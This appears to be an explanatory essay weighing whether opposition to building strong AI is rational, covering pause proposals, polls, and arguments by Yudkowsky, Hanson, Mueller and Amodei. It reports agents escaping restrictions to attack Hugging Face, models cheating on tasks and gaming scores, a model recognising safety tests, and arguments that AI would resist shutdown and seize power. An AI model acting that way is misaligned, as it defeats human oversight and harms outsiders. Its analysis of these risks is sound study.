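# Is Opposition to Developing Strong AI Rational Caution or Fear of the Unknown?

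## What the dispute is about and what would make opposition rational

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, unlike programs built for a single job, such as playing Go or steering a car. Several large technology companies are trying to build it. Some people want governments to slow, pause or forbid the attempt because they think it could end in catastrophe. Others think this wariness is an instinctive reaction to something unfamiliar, or argue that people would die because of the delay, since strong AI might speed up medical progress.

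Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A stricter definition comes from *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Under their definition, the system must substantially surpass people in all capacities, including economic and military ones. They also expect the step up from strong AI to be short. They note that in Go and protein-structure prediction, computers spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing it.

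An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, even if it has no malice. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around their restrictions and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), OpenAI traced the episode to its models' habit of cheating to complete tasks. The central fear is that a misaligned superintelligence would cause something far worse, an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

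### What "opposition" can mean

A person can be wary of strong AI without wanting anyone to stop building it. Bensinger and colleagues quote a public statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Someone could sign that statement and still oppose every proposed pause in AI development.

Support for regulation goes further, but lets development continue under rules. For example, Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) considers a moratorium misguided, but grants that some AI failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. For those cases, it proposes wider liability law and perhaps compulsory insurance.

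A pause is a deliberate halt or delay, of any length, in developing or deploying more capable AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favors a mild version he calls "pacing," in which progress stays rapid but is slower than it could be. Senator Bernie Sanders wants advanced development to stop completely and immediately.

A ban that lasts until safety is shown has no fixed length. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered scientists and public figures to demand such a ban, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. According to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would be lifted once there was both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell,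 calls the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

Permanent refusal has no conditions for lifting it. Sanders also calls for permanent refusal of superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. But he describes superintelligence as a mind operating beyond human control. This makes the danger part of the definition, so it is unclear what he would think of a superintelligence that people could control.

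In practice these positions overlap. A ban that waits for scientific consensus becomes permanent if the consensus never comes, and critics of a pause often fear that nobody would ever end it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that risk is low because, if the technology is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. Whether a pause amounts to refusal therefore depends on what governments and companies would do afterwards, rather than on how the demand is worded.

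People regularly cite evidence of one form of opposition to support another. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, presented the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes everyone who wants some regulation but no ban, and anyone who had no opinion. Critics can just as easily make the opposite mistake by treating one campaigner's permanent opposition as the view of everybody who would like outside inspectors.

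### Who takes which side

The technology industry is itself divided. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI development, with independent evaluators inside the companies and coordination between governments. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who broadly agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to set its own safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, said that market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. His view is close to that of accelerationists, who think AI should advance faster or at least that nobody should slow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that side a different kind of argument in a 2026 paper that weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths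 that superintelligence might prevent.

Outside the companies, the best-known quarrel of the year is between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reads both men as saying that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. If that reading is right, they favour nearly the same policy despite disagreeing widely about the risk.

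### The Quillette exchange of 2017–2018

Pinker's letters appeared in Quillette, an online magazine that had hosted the same argument nine years earlier, well before ChatGPT was released. The evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint opened that earlier debate with *Irrational AI-nxiety*. Clint argues that in prehistory, without courts or police, unfamiliar people were a standing threat, so natural selection favoured alarm at small signs of outsiders' minds, such as tracks or an abandoned camp. Signs of greater ability caused more alarm, so a sophisticated weapon was scarier than a fishing pole. Clint thinks the same reflex explains why people imagine aliens as conquerors and ghosts as psychopaths, and why they fear a machine with a powerful mind.

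Clint's essay also makes claims about AI itself. He argues that intelligence does not bring aggression, since pandas are far smarter than wasps but less aggressive, and that aggression is a complex adaptation that does not appear by accident. He also says that people will shape AI to serve them, as they shaped dogs, and that human-like AI was "unlikely in the next few decades". His conclusion that there was little cause for alarm depends mainly on these claims, which could be true or false regardless of what our ancestors felt about footprints. He weakens them by remarking that he knew of nobody qualified to predict the future of AI.

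The first reply came from a neurologist, in Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017). It accepts Clint's diagnosis of the fear of hostile machines, but warns that smartphones and the internet may damage memory and attention. Wariness of technology people already use doesn't support a fear of strong AI, though a survey could easily record both as "worried about AI".

The second reply, Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety*, challenges Clint directly. It rejects the phrase "fear of the unknown" because there are "plenty of reasons to be concerned that we already know about". One comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who imagines that people build a perfectly moral superintelligence. It studies human values and finds that we consider relieving suffering more urgent than adding to happiness, and that bad experiences almost always outweigh good ones in the lives of living creatures.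 Since nobody suffers from not existing, it concludes that the kind thing to do is to end conscious life. Another reason it gives is an arms race, in which armies would build strong AI first, for domination, because no sensible investor would pay for it.

The fear therefore rested on specific reasons rather than mere unfamiliarity, though those reasons were not necessarily good. Metzinger's conclusion depends on the premise that suffering outweighs happiness, which the essay's author admits is the hardest to prove. The forecast about investors failed, since private companies now lead the field. Clint's timetable has also failed. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, cites an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Both writers had tied their cases to predictions that events could test but a study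 of their motives could not.

### Three tests of rationality

"Is the opposition rational?" combines three questions: how a person came to a belief, whether the belief fits the evidence, and whether opposing development makes sense. The answers can differ for the same person.

A belief passes the test of formation if the person reached it by a process that tends to lead to the truth. Psychological studies are relevant to this test because they can show, for instance, whether fear of AI is related to a general trait such as intolerance of uncertainty, the tendency to experience unknown outcomes as threatening. A belief passes the test of fit if it matches the evidence now available, however it was formed. The material relevant to this test is the arguments about how advanced AI would behave, the behavior of existing systems, and the record of past forecasts. Studies of why experts disagree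 are relevant to both tests because they can show whether the experts differ in what they know or in how they reason.

The test of action takes the belief as given and asks whether the policy someone favours serves that person's values. A little notation helps. Let *p* be the chance of existential catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and *q* the chance if there is a pause first. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the delay, measured in the same units. On a simple reckoning a pause is worthwhile when

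(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

A high *p* alone does not make opposition rational. If the risk is 30% with or without a pause, the pause does not improve safety, while a pause that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% could be very valuable. Research on whether delay would improve safety bears on *p* − *q*. Values affect *L* and *C*. A person who counts future generations will set *L* far higher than one who counts only people alive today. No experiment can settle which of them is right, though a formal model can show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

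A student who heard from a well-informed lecturer in 2021 that language models cannot do simple sums would have been sensible to believe it. Alexander recalls that GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. An essay on academics' hostility to AI, *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, likewise allows that it is "probably rational" to adopt criticisms common in one's circle, even if motivated reasoning and the wish to signal an identity also play a part. But GPT-4 could add the trophies. If the student still holds the opinion in 2026, it was reasonably formed but no longer fits the evidence.

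A film-goer may be in the reverse position. Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson (2021) cite research finding that exposure to science fiction predicts fear of AI beyond what demographic differences explain. Suppose a lifetime of robot films has left someone feeling that there is about a one in ten chance of disaster. Films are a poor guide to the future, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If those researchers are anywhere near right, the film-goer's number fits the evidence by luck. If the films had instead left them certain that the next model will kill everyone, the belief would also fail on fit, but campaigning for a ban would still pass on action because it is a reasonable response to that belief.

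Someone can also judge the danger of AI correctly and still back a policy that increases it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, and Sanders quoted him when calling for an immediate pause. Patel objected that pausing now would make a takeover more likely, because computing hardware would keep accumulating during the halt and a global halt would be hard to sustain. In the notation above, he thinks *q* is larger than *p*. He would support a later pause to make sure that systems about to begin rapid self-improvement are well monitored and aligned. Similarly, the columnist Andrew Sharp, in *Some of All Fears* (2026), calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible".

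### The genetic fallacy

Someone who rejects a belief as false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" means "relating to origin." In the terms above, they mistake a failure on formation for a failure on fit.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to judging AI warnings purely by their psychological origins. Thelot infers from their similarities to older apocalyptic visions that policymakers can give them less weight, and that they are interesting more for the "repressed ancient anxieties" behind them. The psychologist Iris Berent (2020) is more careful at first. *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* traces the story of the rebellious machine to a principle of human cognition and concedes that "none of this proves" a robot rebellion impossible. A few lines later, though, it calls the scenarios "improbable" and the fears "irrational". The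 psychology does not show that the scenarios are improbable, which would take an argument about machines. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias also explains the fear psychologically, but rightly does not conclude that it is unfounded. It says that people feel an inherited wariness of powerful and unfamiliar creatures, and that they may feel it "rightfully" toward advanced AI.

Clint's best illustration is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, which makes visitors' palms sweat even though they are safe. We know they are safe because engineers calculated the load and tested the glass. Evolution would explain the sweating equally well if the glass were about to crack, so the explanation doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

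The origins of a fear still matter because they affect how much weight to give the fear as evidence. Suppose other evidence suggests a 10% chance of catastrophe. If people would be just as afraid whether or not the danger were real, learning that they are afraid should leave the estimate at 10%. A good psychological explanation can therefore be a reason to disregard the fear as evidence, but not a reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

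The same holds for hope. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) admits to being "temperamentally upbeat" and drawn to whatever beliefs about AI are furthest from the Unabomber's. People may be drawn to the view that superintelligence will soon cure ageing because they want to live longer. That wish is at least as old as the fear of outsiders, and it has no bearing on whether the cures will come.

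Each side most readily attributes the other's position to commercial interest. Some commentators say that AI companies talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is a fair answer to the charge of insincerity, but even insincere warnings could be correct. On the other side, Huang's company would lose sales in a slowdown, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Those interests are a reason to check the two men's claims against other evidence, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

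## Arguments that the fear is unfounded, and the replies

Whether fear of strong AI fits the evidence depends first on the argument behind it. The fullest statement of that argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Some sceptics dispute a step in the argument, others explain why people find it frightening, and many do both without distinguishing the two.

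### The case for danger

The argument has five premises:

1. Companies are building strong AI, and progress will not stop at the human level.
2. An AI that can finish long and difficult projects will behave as though it has goals.
3. Capability does not bring good goals with it, and today's training methods will produce goals that developers did not intend.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
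5. A superintelligence acting on those reasons would overpower people, who could not then correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods will probably kill everyone. The leaders of their institute put the chance above 90% if governments do not intervene.

The claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level rests partly on differences between computer and brain hardware. Bensinger and colleagues note that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal also limited how large human brains could evolve to be, while a company that wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips.

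The premise about goals concerns behaviour, though it is easy to misread as a claim about feelings. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. The chess program Stockfish does this, since it always plays to win and changes its plan at once when a move gets in the way. Bensinger and colleagues argue that any system able to complete long projects must be similar, because surprises usually defeat the first plan and the system has to keep finding other ways to the same end.

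Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the classic reason why such a system's goals need not be good, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This makes bad goals possible, and Bensinger and colleagues argue that the way developers train AI makes them likely. Developers reward the behaviour they can see but cannot check what goal produced it. Natural selection similarly "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes. It left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until people invented junk food.

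A system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, so a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. So is a person who tries to give it a different goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long held this position. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) says there is no reason to expect "human motivations such as lust for power" in machines, but notes that more resources help with nearly every goal.

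If the last premise is true, developers can't follow their usual practice of letting a system fail and then repairing it. They can practise on weaker systems, but Bensinger and colleagues doubt that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones. They compare relying on such tests to judging whether someone would abuse real power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being observed.

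The argument depends most on the third premise. Its conclusion follows only if the system's goals are bad enough that it would do better without people. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a supplement page about the book's fictional AI, Yudkowsky and Soares summarise their argument that an AI's preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and that even small differences will be enough for it to prefer a world without us. The junk-food analogy supports the first claim far better than the second. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

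To show that the fear is unfounded, a sceptic has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely or that several are doubtful. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a sceptic persuades that person to cut one premise to 20%, the result falls to about 8%, but few people would call worry about an 8% chance of extinction unfounded.

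### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, tries to do the latter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). In an earlier paper for the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, he objected to three premises as connected fallacies: the idea of general intelligence in machines, the projection of human motives onto them, and the assumption that superior calculation brings control over physical resources and institutions.

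Mueller points out that computer scientists disagree about whether general intelligence means matching people or surpassing them, and even about what human intelligence is. For example, Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises a commentary in *Nature* which declared that strong AI had already arrived. He objects that the commentary relies on functionalism, the theory that behaving like a mind is enough to count as one.

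The case for danger does not depend on the word "intelligence", however. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists abilities instead. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Whether someone will build such a system does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Recent progress has also weakened this part of Mueller's case more than any other. In January 2026 Georgia Tech summarised his view that fast calculation does not make AI creative or capable of complex problem-solving. Later that year an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a result Alexander cites in his letter to Pinker.

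Mueller's second charge is projection. His example is an AI that went in circles in a boat-racing video game because this earned more points than winning the race. Mueller blames the scoring system, and says that a machine that disregards its instructions has not come alive. He compares it to a company that obeys the letter of a regulation while doing harm. Others share this suspicion. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a talk show that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle, went to a website for hiring people. It argues that such stories reveal more about us than about language models. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the blog Computational Complexity's review of the book, the reviewer has "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should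 reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that projection is a mistake. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also from the supplement, they reject the idea that AIs will turn on us because they resent unpaid work, even though it would support their conclusion. They fear that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect of something else. They also describe the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine without human feelings cannot do what people use those feelings to do. The chess champion Garry Kasparov declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, partly because machines lack intuition and imagination. Deep Blue, which had no intuition or passion for chess, beat him in 1997.

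On this account, the boat illustrates the danger because its developers wanted it to win races and training gave it a different aim. Mueller answers that "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". That is true of today's systems, and Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Amodei describes a model that cheated in real training environments after Anthropic had told it not to, and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help expose flaws in the environments. But the fix depended on Anthropic noticing the fault and the model being unable to prevent the repair. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither to be true of a superintelligence.

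Progress in 2025–2026 has weakened, but not refuted, the charge that people who fear AI are projecting human traits onto it. AI agents now work around obstacles when pursuing long tasks, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, and a person can observe this without attributing feelings to them. However, the case for danger requires agents to have aims that last beyond the task, and this behavior does not establish that they do.

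Mueller says that an AI would need robots to act in the physical world, and a power supply and infrastructure to maintain itself, and that a data centre alone does not provide these. He adds that physics limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. Amodei replies that an AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up research on new ones. It might not even need them, since people already do a lot for others they have never met.

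That is a good answer to the claim that software cannot act in the world, but a weaker one to the point about maintenance. A system that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose power, so it would have to keep people alive and working until machines could replace them. Mueller's objection is therefore a reason to think sudden extinction less likely, but it does not rule out a slow loss of control. Progress in robotics would weaken the objection, while progress in mathematics and programming has little effect on it.

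### Hanson on outsiders, competition and descendants

The economist Robin Hanson begins his 2023 Quillette essay opposing a moratorium with the motives of people who worry about AI. People have a long history of "othering", or uniting against a group because it seems dangerously different, and Hanson thinks they are now doing it to AIs. He attributes this partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

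Hanson's account of why people worry does not refute any of the five premises. It is also hard to reconcile with Mueller's, because Mueller thinks that worried people imagine machines as too human, while Hanson thinks they imagine them as too alien. Prejudice against a human group is a mistake because its members are much like everybody else. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of AIs, so Hanson cannot assume it. He argues for it by saying that he expects companies to design AIs that think and act roughly like people, because AIs will have to fill jobs made for people.

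Hanson's economic argument is much stronger, and in it he does dispute premises. He expects many organisations to supply many AIs of similar ability, and change to be rapid but mostly gradual. He also expects makers and customers to choose the values their AIs act on, and to test for faults because they will bear most of the losses from any failure. He compares the worst failures to military coups or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, which are bad but rarely threaten the rest of the world.

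Hanson then asks why people so seldom band together to seize what others own. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property. He says economists think that threats of punishment and disapproval, more than kindness, stop them, along with the fear that one successful grab would encourage another against the first winners. If so, AIs without human morals might obey the law for the same reasons. He accepts, however, that a coalition of AIs might violently seize human property, and that most people might then die.

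The retiree example is an imperfect comparison because workers expect to be old themselves one day and an AI does not. Deterrence also requires someone strong enough to punish, but the case for danger concerns a system that nobody could punish. Hanson's argument therefore works best if no AI, or alliance of AIs, gets far ahead of everyone else.

Amodei gives two reasons to doubt that rival AIs would hold one another in check. Companies use similar training methods, and may build their systems on a handful of underlying models, so the systems could fail in the same way at the same time. And if attack is easier than defence in some technology, a few misaligned AIs could do great damage even among many good ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that the balance among people depends partly on limits that copies of one model would not have: a person can be in only one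 place at a time, grows old and dies, and has to rely on others who may not cooperate.

Testing has also become less reassuring than it looked in 2023. Hanson anticipated that AIs might deceive when they could get away with it, and answered that people do too, which is why we test in unusual situations. But an unusual situation is a poor test if the model can tell it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated a situation as real, it behaved worse.

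The events of 2025–2026 also count against other parts of Hanson's case. He called AIs "still quite weak" and a long way from any large economic effect, but by January 2026 Amodei knew very strong engineers who handed almost all their programming to AI. Hanson allowed for harm to outsiders but treated it as the exception, and the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that had not built the agents responsible. He was right, though, to expect several strong competitors, and no single AI has pulled far ahead of the rest.

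Hanson also regards advanced AIs as our descendants, and argues that later generations always diverge from their ancestors. On this view, someone who fears a civilisation run by AIs is objecting to something that has always happened. Hanson says that a proposal to stop all change "may be a proposal worth considering" if we like where we are, but that AI is not the underlying problem.

This argument is about values, so better AI cannot refute it. It changes how bad losing control would be (*L*), but not how likely that is. It applies only to a peaceful handover, since having grandchildren who adopt strange customs is not like being killed by them. The analogy is also weaker if the handover is quick, because earlier generations mostly died before their descendants had changed much. Hanson himself notes that in an economy run by AIs, people might live through changes that would otherwise have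 taken thousands of years.

### The neophobia diagnosis

The management scholar Manfred Kets de Vries gives a purer version of the "fear of the unknown" explanation in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. He thinks that every significant advance has met with neophobia, an irrational fear or dislike of anything new. In his view, science fiction primed people to fear AI, which has become "the new bogeyman". His precedents include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery, and early customers who exaggerated the dangers of electricity.

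Most of this concerns motive, and even as an account of motive it fits some of the cases badly. Kets de Vries himself says the Luddites attacked the machines to protect their jobs, and he concedes that new technologies brought "initial dislocation and hardships". The weavers had a specific reason to object that had little to do with novelty.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why experts worry. Bensinger and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed the statement on extinction risk. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and on another occasion put the existential threat at more than 50%. These figures are too far apart to rely on either, but he can hardly be afraid of AI because it is new to him. He says that researchers designed the learning algorithm,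 but that once the resulting network becomes complicated, they know no more about what happens inside it than about what happens inside a brain. Fear of the unknown can be reasonable when even experts don't understand how a powerful machine works.

Kets de Vries makes two claims about AI itself. He says that people have used it for decades without the feared disaster, and that it is "nothing more than a tool". Decades of safe use would be good evidence if future systems resembled past ones, but the case for danger concerns systems that differ from them in ways that affect safety. The description of AI as a tool has also become less accurate, because some AI systems can now work on their own for days and get around restrictions their owners have placed on them, which a hammer cannot do.

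He thinks the most serious threat is that people will deliberately misuse AI. But misuse is also a reason to be wary of strong AI, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about machines' goals. Amodei observes that someone with the skill to release a plague usually has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but contagious agents were beyond its abilities. Amodei fears that AI will give would-be killers a virologist's skill.

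### Amodei against first principles

Amodei takes these dangers seriously, so his criticism of other worried people is more interesting than a flat denial. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In part of the essay, Amodei complains about "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

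That complaint is about how people argue and does not challenge their premises. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody can discuss Amodei's own ambition, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", without sounding like science fiction.

Amodei also disputes the pessimists' premises. As he describes it, they reason that developers train an AI on many tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the AI learns to seek power everywhere, including in the real world. He thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, it is very hard to predict how an AI will apply its training to new situations, and people who do not build these systems every day underestimate how often a tidy story turns out to be wrong.

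He singles out one hidden assumption, that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from. Later training selects among these personas more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods purely from its goal.

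In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers used to give their imagined superintelligence only one goal, making paperclips, because that made the mechanics easier to explain. One that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would have the same use for resources. This answers Amodei's point about a single goal, but he also doubts that models choose their actions purely by calculating what serves their goals. Mowshowitz replies that power would also be useful to a system that followed rules or cultivated virtues. He adds that a sufficiently advanced AI would lose its psychological quirks and act close to optimally, much as people do when they become very good at something narrow.

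The second reply is the kind of prediction that Amodei distrusts. He and his critics disagree about whether the personas of present models will survive as the models become far more capable. Neither side has seen a superintelligence, so Amodei relies on observations of present models, while his critics rely on an argument about future ones.

Häggström calls Amodei's treatment of the problem a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. If years in the laboratory have shown Amodei that the pessimists' predictions will fail in ways that favour humanity, he should explain his reasoning. The research on personas partly does this, but the remark about people who do not build AI every day does not, because outsiders cannot check it. Häggström also objects to the word "inevitably", which Amodei attaches to his opponents' prediction. An argument that fails to prove doom is certain can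 still show that it is likely. Harlan Stewart, a campaigner quoted by Mowshowitz, goes further and accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof.

Unpredictability does not favour either side by itself, because it makes it as hard to show from first principles that an AI won't seek power as to show that it will. Amodei accepts this, and offers what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimistic case. He argues that AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be persistent and some destructive. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player. He rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". On his view, the third and fourth of the five premises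 are less likely to hold, but the chance that they do is not near zero.

The events of 2026 have not settled whether he is right to lower it. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack on a habit of cheating, which fits Amodei's picture of models acquiring odd traits during training. The attack also fits the older argument, since the agents treated the restrictions as obstacles to their task.

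## What surveys and experiments show about public wariness

The general public is wary of AI too, at least in the United States. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on the pace of AI development in the country. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

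That answer does not specify what they fear. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. About eight in ten of those polled said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers.

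### How wording changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys. It includes only surveys with random samples, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. All five found more people negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended on the answer choices. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

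Quinnipiac's next poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The combined 73% therefore measures how many people take the possibility seriously, but gives little indication of how likely they think it is. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

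Support for halting development varies even more with the wording. For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to agree or disagree with a series of statements. 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it is controllable. Quinnipiac instead gave people four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

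These questions differ in scope as well as format, since "powerful" AI is a wider category than "smarter-than-human" AI, but much of the fall from 82% to 30% probably comes from offering a milder alternative. People who only want more caution will agree with a call for a halt if their only other choice is to disagree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These polls show majority support for slowing down, but they do not establish it for a full stop.

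Some survey questions include a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress, and 9% preferred speed. But slower progress is abstract, and neither question mentioned patients who might die waiting for a cure, the harm that matters most in Bostrom's argument. The answers therefore do not show how people would weigh that harm.

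### Do people fear what they don't know?

Wariness of AI has grown in the United States. If it were mainly a reaction to something unfamiliar, it should have faded as people got used to the technology. When Pew first asked Americans whether they were concerned or excited about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, though Pew had also changed its description of AI slightly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, likewise found Americans using AI more and liking it less.

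Comparisons between groups support the same conclusion. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Gallup (2026) notes that the youngest adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. Gallup has also found a similar pattern between countries, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI will do.

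None of this proves that using AI makes people afraid of it. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, and young people may be worried about their careers. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the research, the psychiatrist Jo (2026) thinks that job insecurity is the more likely cause of anxiety among young adults. Jo also cites studies that found high anxiety among people over 60 and among those who understand AI poorly, which fits the "fear of the unknown" explanation better. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't necessarily make a person familiar with superintelligence, which nobody has seen. The polls are evidence against the idea that people dislike AI because it is new to them, but they don't rule out a fear of what it might become.

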